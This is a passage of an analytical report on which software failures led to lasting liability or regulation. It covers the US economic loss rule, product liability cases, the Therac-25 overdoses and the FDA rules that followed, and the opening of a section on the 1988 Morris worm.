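# Which software failures led to lasting liability or regulation, and which did not

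## How the law treats harm from software, and what counts as lasting change

Software liability law determines who pays when a computer program causes harm. In the United States, the outcome depends heavily on the kind of harm. A developer can owe millions of dollars if their code injures someone, but usually owes little or nothing if it only causes financial loss, no matter how careless the work was.

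Occasionally a failure becomes famous enough to call that arrangement into question. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted much of the early internet. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software pushed their noses down. Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging tool that came to light in 2021, exposed servers around the world to attack, and in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers worldwide. Some of these failures were followed by laws and regulatory practices that are still in force, while others had little lasting effect. Telling them apart requires knowing how the law already treated harmful software and having a test for what counts as a change.

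### Bugs and vulnerabilities

A bug is any flaw in code that makes a system behave in a way nobody wanted. For example, programs that stored the year as two digits risked failing when 1999 turned into 2000. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read, alter or destroy data. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, gives the example of a database that receives input its developer never expected. If the database only shows an error message, it has a bug, but if the user can craft the input so that the database reveals or erases records, the bug is also a vulnerability.

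The difference between a vulnerability and an ordinary bug matters more legally than technically. No technical line separates them, and a bug that looks harmless can become a vulnerability years later, when someone works out how to exploit it. But apart from the cost of patching it, a vulnerability such as Log4Shell does no damage until someone attacks, so there is always someone else to blame. An ordinary bug, such as the one in CrowdStrike's update, can do damage without an attacker.

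### How software harm reaches the law

Only a customer who has a contract with the vendor can sue for breach, and only over promises the vendor made. Vendors rarely promise much. Musser writes that very few are "so foolish" as to guarantee a program's security or usability, since they would have to pay if it fell short.

Negligence is part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which applies whether or not the two sides have a contract. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and so caused harm of a kind the law recognizes. Judges normally decide whether a duty existed, and juries decide whether the defendant was careless. A judge who finds no duty therefore ends the case before anyone examines how the developer worked.

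Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injury or damage from a defective product, even when the person harmed never dealt with the manufacturer. In a negligence case over software, a court would examine the developer's process, such as testing and review, whereas in a product liability case it examines the code itself and whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Courts disagree on whether software alone is a "product". Where they have let suits over code go ahead, the code usually controlled a physical device.

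Some public authorities, called licensing regulators, must give permission before anyone may sell or use a product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for many medical devices and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft, but most software needs no such permission. Agencies with broader responsibilities act afterwards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and in its case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court accepted in 2015 that these can include poor data security. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. In its case against the software company SolarWinds, a federal judge held in 2024 that misleading statements about security could break securities law, but rejected the agency's argument that existing statutes also required particular security measures.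 Musser notes that this kind of enforcement penalizes companies without compensating the people they harmed.

Criminal law targets the attacker. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who break into computers and does not apply when a program fails by itself.

A private suit needs a victim, but a regulator can penalize a company simply for missing a standard. In practice, though, regulators often act only after news of a data breach or some other incident, according to DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate*, which reviews 123 writings on the subject. A failure can thus change when officials use a power without changing the power itself.

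### Why financial loss is different

Most standalone software cannot physically hurt anyone. It can stop a firm's computers, expose customers' data or delete records. US courts generally treat these harms as pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or damage to other property. The economic loss rule generally bars negligence suits over such losses.

*The Economic Loss Rule* (Farnsworth, 2016) explains the rule for products with a toaster. Anyone injured when the toaster explodes can sue the seller in tort, but a buyer whose toaster won't toast can sue only in contract. Contract law also governs damage that a product does to itself. In *East River S.S. Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a commercial buyer whose product has harmed only itself has a claim under the warranty but not in product liability. That was a maritime case,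 but every state accepts the basic distinction that the toaster illustrates.

Courts give two justifications, which apply to different victims. When the parties are strangers, courts worry about unlimited liability. In Farnsworth's example, a trucker destroys a low bridge by trying to pass under it, and a restaurant on the far side loses business. The restaurant cannot sue the trucker. If it could, so could its suppliers and every other business along the road, and the trucker's liability for one careless act would have no natural limit. Software makes this worry worse because a single update can reach millions of machines in an hour.

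Where the parties have a contract, the reasoning is that they could have bargained over who would bear the loss, and the price presumably reflects what they agreed. A buyer who could sue in tort anyway would get protection the contract left out. This reasoning is more convincing for two shipping companies with lawyers than for someone who clicks "I agree" on terms the vendor will not discuss.

Farnsworth, who led the drafting of the volume on economic harm in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2020), a widely cited summary of US law, has reservations about the rule. He argues that a ruinous financial loss can be far worse than a minor injury, and that courts should refuse a claim only where one of the two justifications really applies. Courts already make exceptions for clients suing lawyers or accountants whose negligence cost them money, and Musser would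 extend something similar to the customers of software developers. Congress has passed none of the proposals to make developers liable, though the European Union has rewritten its product liability rules.

The rule also differs from state to state. According to Farnsworth, its name appeared in fewer than thirty American cases before 1985 and in more than 5,000 since, and judges have never agreed on one meaning. Florida limits it to product liability. Texas applies it strictly. Its supreme court refused to let a building contractor sue the owner's architect over faulty plans that had raised the contractor's costs. A post on the legal blog SCOTXblog, *The economic loss rule in Texas is more restrictive than the Restatement*, contrasts that approach with the Institute's. After a data breach at the retailer Target, a federal judge reviewed eleven states' versions and found that in six of them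 the rule did not, on its face, block the claims. Musser calls developers' protection near-immunity because it has such gaps.

Vendors often use liability caps, which are contract clauses that limit what they must pay if the product fails, often to a sum tied to the fees the customer paid. Courts routinely enforce these caps, even in standard contracts the customer could not negotiate. The main exception is gross negligence, which is carelessness so serious that some courts will not let a contract excuse it. An article in the Daily Journal of Commerce makes this point about construction contracts in Washington State. Delta Air Lines alleged gross negligence when it sued CrowdStrike over the 2024 outage.

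### One error, two victims

Suppose a developer writes a module, then abandons it but leaves it in the code. Years later, a faulty cable sends a signal that triggers the old module. The program crashes, and so does the safety check that should have shut everything down in an orderly way. One copy of this code runs a heart monitor in an operating room, and another runs a mail-order company's servers.

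In October 2004, Paramjit Singh went into a hospital in Everett, Washington, for a fairly routine bypass operation. A monitor made by Edwards Lifesciences malfunctioned and its fail-safes shut off, and the catheter in Singh's heart heated up until it destroyed the heart. A mechanical device kept Singh alive for 11 weeks until a transplant, and the drugs that protected the new heart then caused blood cancer.

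Edwards Lifesciences had known about the bug in its monitors for six years before Singh's surgery. According to the Court of Appeals of Washington in *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences Corp.* (2009), the company's principal software designer described it in a July 1998 memorandum. In 2002, a catheter caught fire during an operation in Japan, moments after it had left the patient's body. The company traced the heating to the same leftover software, but decided to remove it only from monitors that came in for repair and did not warn hospitals about the rest. The hospital in Everett had eleven of the monitors. Three had been in for repair and were safe, but Singh's surgeons used one of the other eight.

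Singh could sue Edwards without having a contract with it, because product liability does not require one. Edwards eventually admitted that it owed compensation and argued only that the hospital should share the cost. The jury awarded the family $31.75 million, plus $8.35 million in punitive damages. The trial judge let the award stand, saying that the company "chose to cross their fingers and roll the dice", as HeraldNet reported in *Jury's $40 million award stands in cooked-heart case*. The appeals court also upheld the award. The hospital received $310,000 on claims that included breach of contract and fraud, a deliberate deception that the economic loss rule does not shield.

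In the mail-order company's case, the servers are down for two days and the company loses $2 million in orders, but nobody is injured and no equipment burns. If it sues for negligence, the developer will invoke the economic loss rule, and in many states a judge would probably dismiss the claim without asking why the old module was still there. A product liability claim fails for the same reason. The company can still sue under the contract, but a typical cap would limit recovery to, at most, the $20,000 it paid for its license. Shoppers whose parcels never came have no contract with the developer and can expect nothing from it.

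A real case in the same state ended much like this. In July 1993 the construction firm Mortenson ordered eight copies of a bid-preparation program from Timberline Software. That December it used the program to prepare a bid for work at a Seattle medical center. The program gave the same error message 19 times on the day of the bid, but Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the job, and then learned that its price was about $1.95 million too low. During the lawsuit, an internal Timberline memorandum surfaced that described a bug in the program and was dated seven weeks before Mortenson's order.

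In *M.A. Mortenson Company, Inc. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000), the Washington Supreme Court upheld a license term that limited Timberline's liability to the license fee. The license was printed on the pouches that held the disks, but Mortenson said it had never seen the terms. The court held that Mortenson had accepted them by using the software, whether or not it had read them, and the case never reached a jury.

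The comparison is imperfect because the facts of the two cases also differed. Edwards knew that its bug could start a fire in an operating room, while Timberline's staff thought their bug was obscure, and Mortenson's estimators had 19 warnings. But the judges in Mortenson's case did not weigh any of this, because the cap decided the claim regardless of who was at fault.

A physically injured victim can sue but still has to prove that the software was to blame. In Alabama in 1987, a two-day-old pickup truck stalled in an intersection and a loaded log truck hit it, killing a seven-year-old passenger. The family blamed a programmed chip in the fuel system. General Motors denied any defect, but it had told its dealers to replace the chip for customers who complained of stalling, and had told nobody else. The trial judge calculated that the company had saved $42 million by not recalling some 600,000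 trucks, at about $70 a truck. The jury awarded $15 million in punitive damages, which the Supreme Court of Alabama cut to $7.5 million in *General Motors Corp. v. Johnston* (1992).

A software fault that occurred once, on an input nobody recorded, is much harder to prove to a jury than a snapped axle. In *Graves v. CAS Medical Systems, Inc.* (2012), the parents of six-month-old India Graves sued over a monitor that should have sounded an alarm when her breathing or heartbeat slowed. She died while connected to it. Her parents said they never heard the alarm, and three experts blamed badly structured code. But the monitor had a separate microphone to detect its alarm, and its log recorded the alarm sounding every time. The experts had done little testing of the software, and they dismissed the log largely because the parents had heard nothing, which was the point in dispute. The Supreme Court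 of South Carolina upheld the exclusion of the experts' testimony, which left the parents without a case.

### What counts as a lasting change

In this report, a lasting change is a liability rule, regulation or institution that followed a failure and was still in force and in use at least five years later. Liability changes when a court or legislature alters who must pay whom. Regulation changes when the state alters what a maker must do to sell a product or keep it in use. An institution is a public or private body with a continuing job, such as investigating failures or coordinating the response to them.

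By this standard, a large payout alone is not a change. The Singh verdict was among the largest in Washington's history, but the jury applied existing product liability law. The FDA investigated, and Edwards recalled the monitors in 2006, under a decades-old system of device regulation. The lawsuit over Mortenson's bad bid did change the law, in the vendor's favor, because Washington's courts had never before decided whether license terms that arrive in the box bind the buyer.

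Three questions apply to every candidate: did the change follow the failure, would it probably have come anyway, and is it still in force and used? The Mortenson ruling illustrates them. The bug led to the lawsuit, and the lawsuit led to the rule. Another disappointed customer's lawsuit would very likely have produced the same rule sooner or later, because the Washington judges adopted the reasoning of earlier courts. A federal appeals court had enforced terms of this kind in 1996 and 1997, and a New York court had done so in 1998. Courts were still routinely enforcing such limits when Musser surveyed the field in 2025.

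Whether a change would have come anyway is usually the hardest of these to settle, and the order of events is not enough to settle it. Software fails so often that nearly any new rule will follow some notorious failure, and a bill's sponsors will cite the latest disaster whether or not it gave them the idea. Proposals can also exist for years before they are adopted. The oldest work in DFRLab's review dates from 1967, almost two decades before the first Therac-25 overdose. Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that moves a problem up the political agenda. Such an event may get an old draft through a legislature unchanged, in which case the failure explains the law's date but not its content.

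The dates and details of a rule are better evidence of what caused it. If a draft existed before the failure, the failure did not inspire the rule, though it may have sped up its adoption. If a clause deals with the exact flaw that caused the harm, and nobody had proposed it earlier, the failure probably did inspire it. If countries or industries that had no such failure adopted the same rule at about the same time, the rule probably had another cause. Often such evidence supports only the conclusion that a rule came sooner, or in a stricter form, than it otherwise would have.

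A statute can remain in force for decades without being enforced, so its continued use has to be checked separately. The evidence is prosecutions, refused approvals, budgets and staff, which take time to build up. Log4Shell does not reach its fifth anniversary until December 2026, and the CrowdStrike outage is less than two and a half years old, so any verdict on their lasting effects is provisional.

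## Therac-25: radiation overdoses and medical device rules

The Therac-25 is the oldest of the five failures, so its legal effects have had the most time to last or fade. It was a medical linear accelerator, which speeds up electrons to make a beam that can destroy tumors. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government company, installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive radiation overdoses.

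Leveson writes in *Safeware* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents. The best account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), reconstructs them from FDA memos, company letters and testimony in lawsuits.

### Software in place of hardware

The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. For shallow tumors, it used the electron beam directly, and magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tumors, it fired the beam at a target to produce X-rays, which passed through a filter that evened out their intensity. The filter absorbed so much energy that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment.

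The magnets, the target and the filter sat on a turntable, and a computer rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. A third position held only a mirror, which let the operator use ordinary light to position the patient. If the machine fired its X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing would weaken the beam before it reached the patient.

AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with independent circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically stop a machine from running in an unsafe state. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware and relied on software instead. A single programmer had developed the software over several years, starting from code for the even older Therac-6 and reusing routines from the Therac-20. The software had very little documentation. When AECL analyzed the machine's safety in March 1983,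 it left out programming errors, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and did not justify the figure.

AECL did not need the FDA's full approval to sell the Therac-25, whereas an aircraft maker would have needed a certificate for a new design. AECL used premarket notification, the normal route for accelerators, in which a firm has to establish that its device is "substantially equivalent" in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. The stricter alternative, premarket approval, required scientific evidence such as controlled studies. The Therac-25 therefore reached patients based on a comparison with older devices, although it lacked safeguards that those devices had.

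### Six overdoses

A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of those who receive it. The doses below are later estimates by physicists and AECL, and Leveson and Turner caution that nobody can establish the exact figures.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
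| June 3, 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 26, 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would otherwise have needed a hip replacement |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No estimate | Survived with scarring and minor disability |
| March 21, 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralyzed; died of complications five months later |
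| April 11, 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died three weeks later |
| January 17, 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Already terminally ill; died of complications in April |

The woman in Marietta felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician said that was impossible. About two weeks later she had matching marks on her chest and back, as though a burn had gone through her body. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it, and three days later the company's engineers said it could not.

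In Hamilton the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the P key, for "proceed", four times, and each time the machine stopped again in the same way, until it locked itself. Pressing P was standard practice because the machines stopped so often without causing harm that operators had learned to carry on. At another clinic, a therapist counted an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days.

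AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault. It suspected a small switch that sensed the turntable's position, redesigned that part of the system, and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". In its report to the FDA, it admitted that it could only suspect the cause. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked for hardware and software changes, including a full shutdown after a dose fault and an independent sensor on the turntable. AECL reduced the number of times an operator could press "proceed" from five to three but did not install the sensor.

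In Yakima, a patient developed red stripes on her hip. The staff knew about AECL's claimed improvement and looked for other causes. They X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, but they did not. When the hospital wrote to AECL, the company answered with two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible, and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". By then AECL had investigated the injury in Hamilton, and the woman in Marietta had sued it three months earlier.

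In the first accident in Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. She pressed P to continue. The patient had felt a jolt like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second burst hit his arm. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

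AECL sent two engineers, who ran tests for a day and could not reproduce the fault. One of them reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient, and they suggested that the hospital had an electrical problem. An independent engineering firm found none. The hospital put the machine back into service on April 7, and four days later the same operator corrected the same typing error for another patient and saw the same message.

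This time Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist, took the machine out of service at once and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, to reproduce the fault. They found that it occurred only when she made the edits quickly. AECL's engineer phoned the next day to say that the error would not appear on the company's own machine. After Hager explained that the edits had to be fast, the error appeared there too.

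### Two defects in the code

The Tyler defect was a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time. One task set the beam's strength from the operator's entries, while another positioned the turntable. Setting the beam involved adjusting several magnets, which took about eight seconds. The program was supposed to check for edits throughout, but it cleared a marker too early and stopped checking after the first magnet. If the operator changed X-ray to electron and got back to the bottom of the screen within those eight seconds, the first task did not register the change. The beam kept its X-ray settings while the turntable moved into position for electrons, and the software apparently did not check that the two matched.

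The Therac-20 had the same bug. At a teaching center in Chicago, fuses on a Therac-20 blew as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began to use it, then stopped blowing for months. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger worked out that the students' odd ways of editing the screen triggered the bug and that the machine's protective circuits kept the beam off each time. Because the same bug killed two people treated with the Therac-25 in Tyler, the cases allow a direct comparison of the two designs.

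The defect behind the 1987 accident in Yakima was simpler. Before treatment, the program had to confirm that the turntable had left the mirror position, but it ran this check only if a certain variable was not zero. The program added one to the variable on every pass through a loop, rather than setting it to a fixed nonzero number, and the loop ran hundreds of times while the operator prepared the patient. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold nothing above 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. When the operator pressed "set" at one of those moments, the program skipped the check and turned on the full beam with only the mirror in its path.

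The causes of the first three overdoses remain unknown, though an FDA official thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the later one in Yakima. Leveson and Turner write that "there will always be another bug," and they consider the individual bugs less important than the decision to rely on software alone to protect the patient from the beam.

### How the regulators and users got the machine fixed

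The FDA first learned of the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department. AECL filed its own report on April 15, 1986, and wrote to its customers the same day, telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch underneath so that nobody could use it. The letter did not describe the defect or mention any danger. On May 2 the FDA declared the machine defective under a 1968 radiation safety law, told AECL to send a proper warning, and demanded a corrective action plan, which the company could not complete without the agency's approval.

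AECL's plan began with six items and went through five revisions in about a year. The FDA asked for software documentation and a test plan. AECL answered in September that no single test plan existed, because it had tested hardware and software "separately and together over many years". The FDA also objected when AECL wanted to keep its numbered malfunction codes and let operators proceed after some dose faults.

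The company was still working through these demands when the second Yakima accident exposed a different defect. The head of the FDA's radiological products division wrote in an internal memo that he was not convinced the machine was free of "other software glitches that could result in serious injury". In February 1987 the FDA and Canada's authorities asked AECL to advise all its customers to stop using the machine for routine treatment, and that advice remained in effect until August.

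The machine's users had organized by then. At their first meeting, in 1986, they complained that AECL told them too little, and several described safety hardware they had built for their own machines. AECL called one clinic's addition redundant. In March 1987 the users, the company and regulators from both countries met and drew up a prioritized list of changes. Gordon Symonds, who had analyzed the machine for the Canadian government after the Hamilton accident, said they reached a consensus in one day.

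The FDA classified the repair as a class I recall, its most serious category. The final plan, dated July 21, 1987, contained more than 20 changes, including a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, regardless of the software, and an independent turntable sensor. The Canadian regulator had requested the sensor before four of the six patients were hurt or had their injuries recognized. At that stage, an FDA reviewer noticed that AECL's test data showed the Tyler bug was still present, which the company attributed to a technician filling in the form incorrectly.

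### Lawsuits that made no law

The economic loss rule did not bar the victims from suing, because they had physical injuries. The woman in Marietta sued AECL and the hospital, among others. The family of the last Yakima patient also sued, alleging that the overdose had hastened his death and increased his suffering. Both cases settled out of court. In at least one of the suits, witnesses testified about how AECL had tested its software, but the case settled before the lawyers could question the programmer. AECL's employees could not describe the programmer's background.

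The Therac-25 lawsuits ended in settlements, so they left no ruling for later courts to follow and contributed little, if anything, to product liability law. Much of what is known about the accidents comes from depositions in those suits. The suits might also have served as a warning, but AECL did not investigate, even though it had notice of the Marietta suit before either Tyler patient was hurt.

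### Did the accidents produce the 1990 Act?

Engineers often credit the Therac-25 with creating modern regulation of medical device software. The timing is consistent with this, since President George H. W. Bush signed the *Safe Medical Devices Act* in November 1990, less than four years after the last overdose.

Manufacturers had been required to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions since December 1984, but hospitals had not. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 required hospitals and nursing homes to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. It also allowed the FDA to order recalls and defined "substantial equivalence" in law. Under that definition, a device with a significant change in design needed evidence that it was as safe and effective as the older one, and it could not raise different questions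 of safety.

None of the provisions on reporting, recalls or equivalence mentions software, although the one on equivalence seems to fit the Therac-25, since replacing interlocks with software is a major design change. Congress was trying to solve a much broader problem. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, had found in 1986 that hospitals reported less than 1 percent of their device problems to the FDA. The legal scholar Leflar argued in *Public Accountability and Medical Device Regulation* (1989) that the FDA had illegally departed from the system of public accountability that Congress set up in 1976.

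Representative Henry Waxman introduced the bill on August 2, 1989, according to LIMSWiki's *Safe Medical Device Amendments of 1990*. That October, GAO sent Waxman, who chaired the responsible subcommittee, *Medical Device Recalls* (1989), which describes every class I device recall of the previous six fiscal years. The report came too late to inspire the bill, but it is a good guide to what Waxman had in view before November 6, the date of the first hearing collected in the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment's *Medical device safety*.

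GAO's list contains 48 recalls. The Therac-25 is case 39, and its short entry records five accelerators, two software defects, a patient death and no premarket approval. It is the only recall that GAO's data attribute to software. Five cases involve replacement heart valves, all linked to deaths, and one of those recalls covered 26,000 valves. Seven involve defibrillator batteries, five involve ventilators, and three involve hospital cribs in which children could become trapped. The report gave Congress more reason to worry about valves and batteries than about software.

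The Act's provisions also fit other device failures better than Therac-25. It required manufacturers to track permanent implants, and life-supporting devices used outside hospitals, so that they could find the patients if something went wrong. Tracking helps when a heart valve may break inside someone's chest, but it would not have helped a clinic with an accelerator, since AECL knew where all eleven machines were. The Act also gave the FDA a new recall power. GAO found that, before this, the agency could not order a device recall without going to court. The FDA had not faced that problem with AECL, because the 1968 law already let it demand a corrective plan for products that emit radiation. The 1990 Act moved the 1968 law into the main statute on food, drugs and devices, as Mulero (2018) explains in *FDA Updates 1989 Policies on Diagnostic X-Rays as Electronic Products*.

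According to GAO's entry, the FDA had no device report on the Therac-25, but Leveson and Turner describe the one that AECL filed in April 1986. GAO warned that the FDA's database contained errors and gaps, so the entry is weak evidence that AECL broke the reporting rule. Hospitals had no duty to report anything, and other users first heard of the accidents largely by word of mouth. This made the Therac-25 a good example of the problem the Act was meant to address, but Congress had hundreds of other examples. The Act would very probably have passed in much the same form if AECL had never built the machine.

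### The FDA's software guidance and the rule on design

The accidents probably had more influence inside the FDA. In July 1987, the month of AECL's final plan, the agency issued a technical reference on software development for its field investigators. In September 1988 it drafted instructions for staff who review computer-controlled devices. In 1991 it issued a version for devices that, like the Therac-25, reach the market as equivalents of existing devices. That April it also released a draft on good manufacturing practice for computerized devices (Diagnostic Imaging, *FDA issues software guidance*, 1991). Leveson and Turner write that the agency had moved since the accidents to include software in its procedures and guidelines. Ed Miller, the FDA official who had dealt with AECL, reviewed their article before publication.

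This is decent evidence that the Therac-25 hastened the guidance, but the FDA might have addressed software anyway. Frank Houston of the FDA warned in 1985 that much life-critical software came from small firms that knew little about safety engineering. Medical physicists had set up a task group on computers in radiation therapy in 1979, before AECL sold its first Therac-25.

In 1989 the FDA drafted a general policy on medical software, but it gave up because the products were multiplying and growing more complex too quickly for one policy to cover, according to Scrip's *US FDA readies to put fingerprints on mobile medical apps*. In 1996 officials were still looking for a way to measure the risk of software, according to Washington Technology's *FDA Considers Software Regulation*. The article cites the blood industry as a warning to software companies, because that industry came under tight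 regulation after it failed to screen out blood infected with HIV.

Some experts did not seem to have the Therac-25 in mind. In *FDA considers a move to regulate hospital patient information software*, Randolph Miller, a former president of the American Medical Informatics Association, said there had been no significant incidents "where medical software has hurt patients". Miller was defending programs that manage patient information, not software that controls radiation machines. Even so, his statement is surprising from a leader of the field if the accidents were driving policy.

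The binding rule, issued in October 1996, required makers of most devices to follow design controls. They had to plan each design, write down its requirements, review it, test it against those requirements, and record any changes. They also had to validate any software in the device by showing that it met users' needs in actual or simulated use. AECL lacked specifications and a test plan, so it would have failed almost every step.

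The FDA's published reasons for its medical device rules are statistical. Law firm Mintz's *Coverage of FDA's AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021) quotes the agency's study of software-related recalls from fiscal years 1983 to 1991, which found that over 90 percent of the failures came from design errors, generally a failure to validate the software before routine production. The Therac-25 recall was one of many in those years. In the same period, GAO found that design problems caused 44 percent of all device recalls, most of which did not involve software.

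Much of the rule also followed ISO 9001, a quality standard for companies in any industry that had included design requirements since 1987. Even firms that made low-risk products such as office furniture were adopting similar procedures at the time. The legal authority came from the 1990 Act, which had extended the FDA's power over manufacturing practice to cover design. The Therac-25 clearly illustrates why the rule makes sense, which may be why people so often mistake it for the cause.

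### How well the rules worked

Hospital reporting worked badly at first. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that hospitals and other facilities sent in about 3,200 reports a year from 1992 to 1995, while the Congressional Budget Office had expected about 40,000 additional reports a year. Over those four years, manufacturers reported 5,976 deaths to the FDA and the facilities reported 978. The difference of about 5,000 is a rough measure of what the facilities failed to report, because manufacturers had to pass on cases even when they believed their device was not to blame.

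Many hospitals did not know about the law. In a 1993 survey of 468 facilities in three states, only 46 percent knew about it. The FDA was partly responsible, since it did not issue final regulations until December 1995, though they were due in 1991. Staff also worried that a report could lead to a lawsuit, even though the Act generally kept such reports out of court. More than half of the reports that did arrive were not required by the law.

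Manufacturers' reports rose from about 19,000 a year before the Act to more than 70,000 a year after it. GAO could not tell how much of the increase began with hospitals, and silicone breast implants accounted for nearly a third of the reports in the peak years. Between March 1994 and April 1995, the FDA built up a backlog of nearly 49,000 malfunction reports, the kind most likely to reveal a problem before it kills someone.

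If the new duty had applied in June 1985, it might have saved two of the Therac-25's victims, but only if the hospital in Marietta had suspected the machine soon enough and somebody at the FDA had read the hospital's half-yearly summary and acted on it. The hospital would have reported a serious injury to AECL, which had already told the hospital's physicist that such an accident could not happen. The FDA would have learned of the case from the summary, due on January 1, 1986, eleven weeks before the first accident in Tyler.

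The design rule's effect is harder to judge, because accidents prevented by good design leave no record. A rise in software recalls would prove little, since devices now contain much more software. The rule could not make a company act on problems it knew about; it was already in force when Edwards Lifesciences left a known bug in its heart monitors.

### What is in force in 2026

Hospitals still have to report deaths and serious injuries, although they now send summaries once a year instead of twice. The FDA can still order recalls, and the 1990 definition of substantial equivalence still governs how most devices that need a review reach the market. These provisions have lasted more than 35 years, so the Act qualifies as a lasting change, but it lacks a strong causal link to the Therac-25.

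Since February 2, 2026, the FDA has applied its Quality Management System Regulation, which replaces most of the 1996 rule's text with ISO 13485, an international standard for makers of medical devices. The standard also requires manufacturers to plan, review, verify and validate a design, so their design duties are much the same as before.

The FDA has updated its guidance on software irregularly. It proposed a replacement for its 1991 document in *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices Containing Software* (1996), issued another version in 2005, and did not finish a thorough revision until June 2023. A lawyer quoted in an article on the website of the law firm Epstein Becker Green complained that the agency had stopped following its 2005 model, in effect leaving companies without guidance. In the 2023 version, the FDA asks for more documentation when a software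 failure could kill or seriously injure someone, and companies must judge this without counting any safeguards. A separate guidance document on cybersecurity dates from February 3, 2026, according to the security company Blue Goat Cyber.

Guidance does not bind companies, but a firm that ignores it can expect questions and delay. The FDA still classifies radiation therapy accelerators as medium-risk devices, and a new model still normally reaches the market through a comparison with an older one. But the FDA now expects to see the software's hazard analysis and test results before the machine treats any patients.

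## The Morris worm: emergency response teams and the prosecution of the attacker

The Therac-25 killed patients but probably had little influence on the rules that followed. The Morris worm injured nobody and destroyed no files, but within six weeks it had led to the creation of an emergency response team that still operates. The attacker was convicted under a computer-crime statute that Congress had already passed. Suppliers of the software the worm exploited acquired no new legal duties.

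### What the worm did

In the fall of 1988, Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell. According to the federal appeals ruling in his case, *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), he wanted to show how weak security was on computer networks. He wrote a program that could break into a machine, copy itself there, and move on to the next without human help. On November 2 he released it from a computer at MIT so that nobody would trace it to Cornell.

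The internet then linked about 60,000 computers and mainly served researchers. The worm could infect only two types of computer, both running variants of the University of California, Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system. It spread in four ways. The mail program, sendmail, had a debugging feature that let a stranger send it commands instead of a message, and many suppliers and administrators had left the feature on. Another program, which gave out information about a machine's users, accepted more text than it had room for, and the excess let the worm take control. The worm also used lists of "trusted" machines whose users could log in without a password, and it guessed passwords. The Purdue computer scientist Eugene Spafford reported in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991) that guessing quickly broke more than half of the passwords at some sites.

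Morris meant the worm to go unnoticed, so he had it check whether a machine already had a copy before installing another. Defenders could have blocked it by programming their machines to always report a copy, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He expected this to do little harm because shutting down a machine stopped the worm, and most machines were shut down every week or two. But the worm checked machines far more often than he had expected, and copies piled up on each machine until it became very slow or crashed.

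When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was too clogged to deliver it in time. A chronology attached to the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) lists a warning, probably the same one, that left Harvard at 3:34 a.m. and took 26 hours to reach MIT. By then programmers at Berkeley had published patches for both programs. Most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening, two days after its release.

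Nobody counted the computers that the worm infected. Most accounts give a figure of 6,000, which GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) traces to press reports. Those reports reportedly relied on an estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of the machines at MIT. Someone then applied that percentage to the whole internet, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000. Fifteen years later, Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000.

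The cost is even less certain. The Harvard researcher put it between $100,000 and $10 million, nearly all of it in staff time and lost use of computers. *WORM Commision Finds Morris Responsible* (Geymont, 1989) reports that a commission of inquiry at Cornell rejected another estimate, of $96 million, as grossly exaggerated and self-serving.

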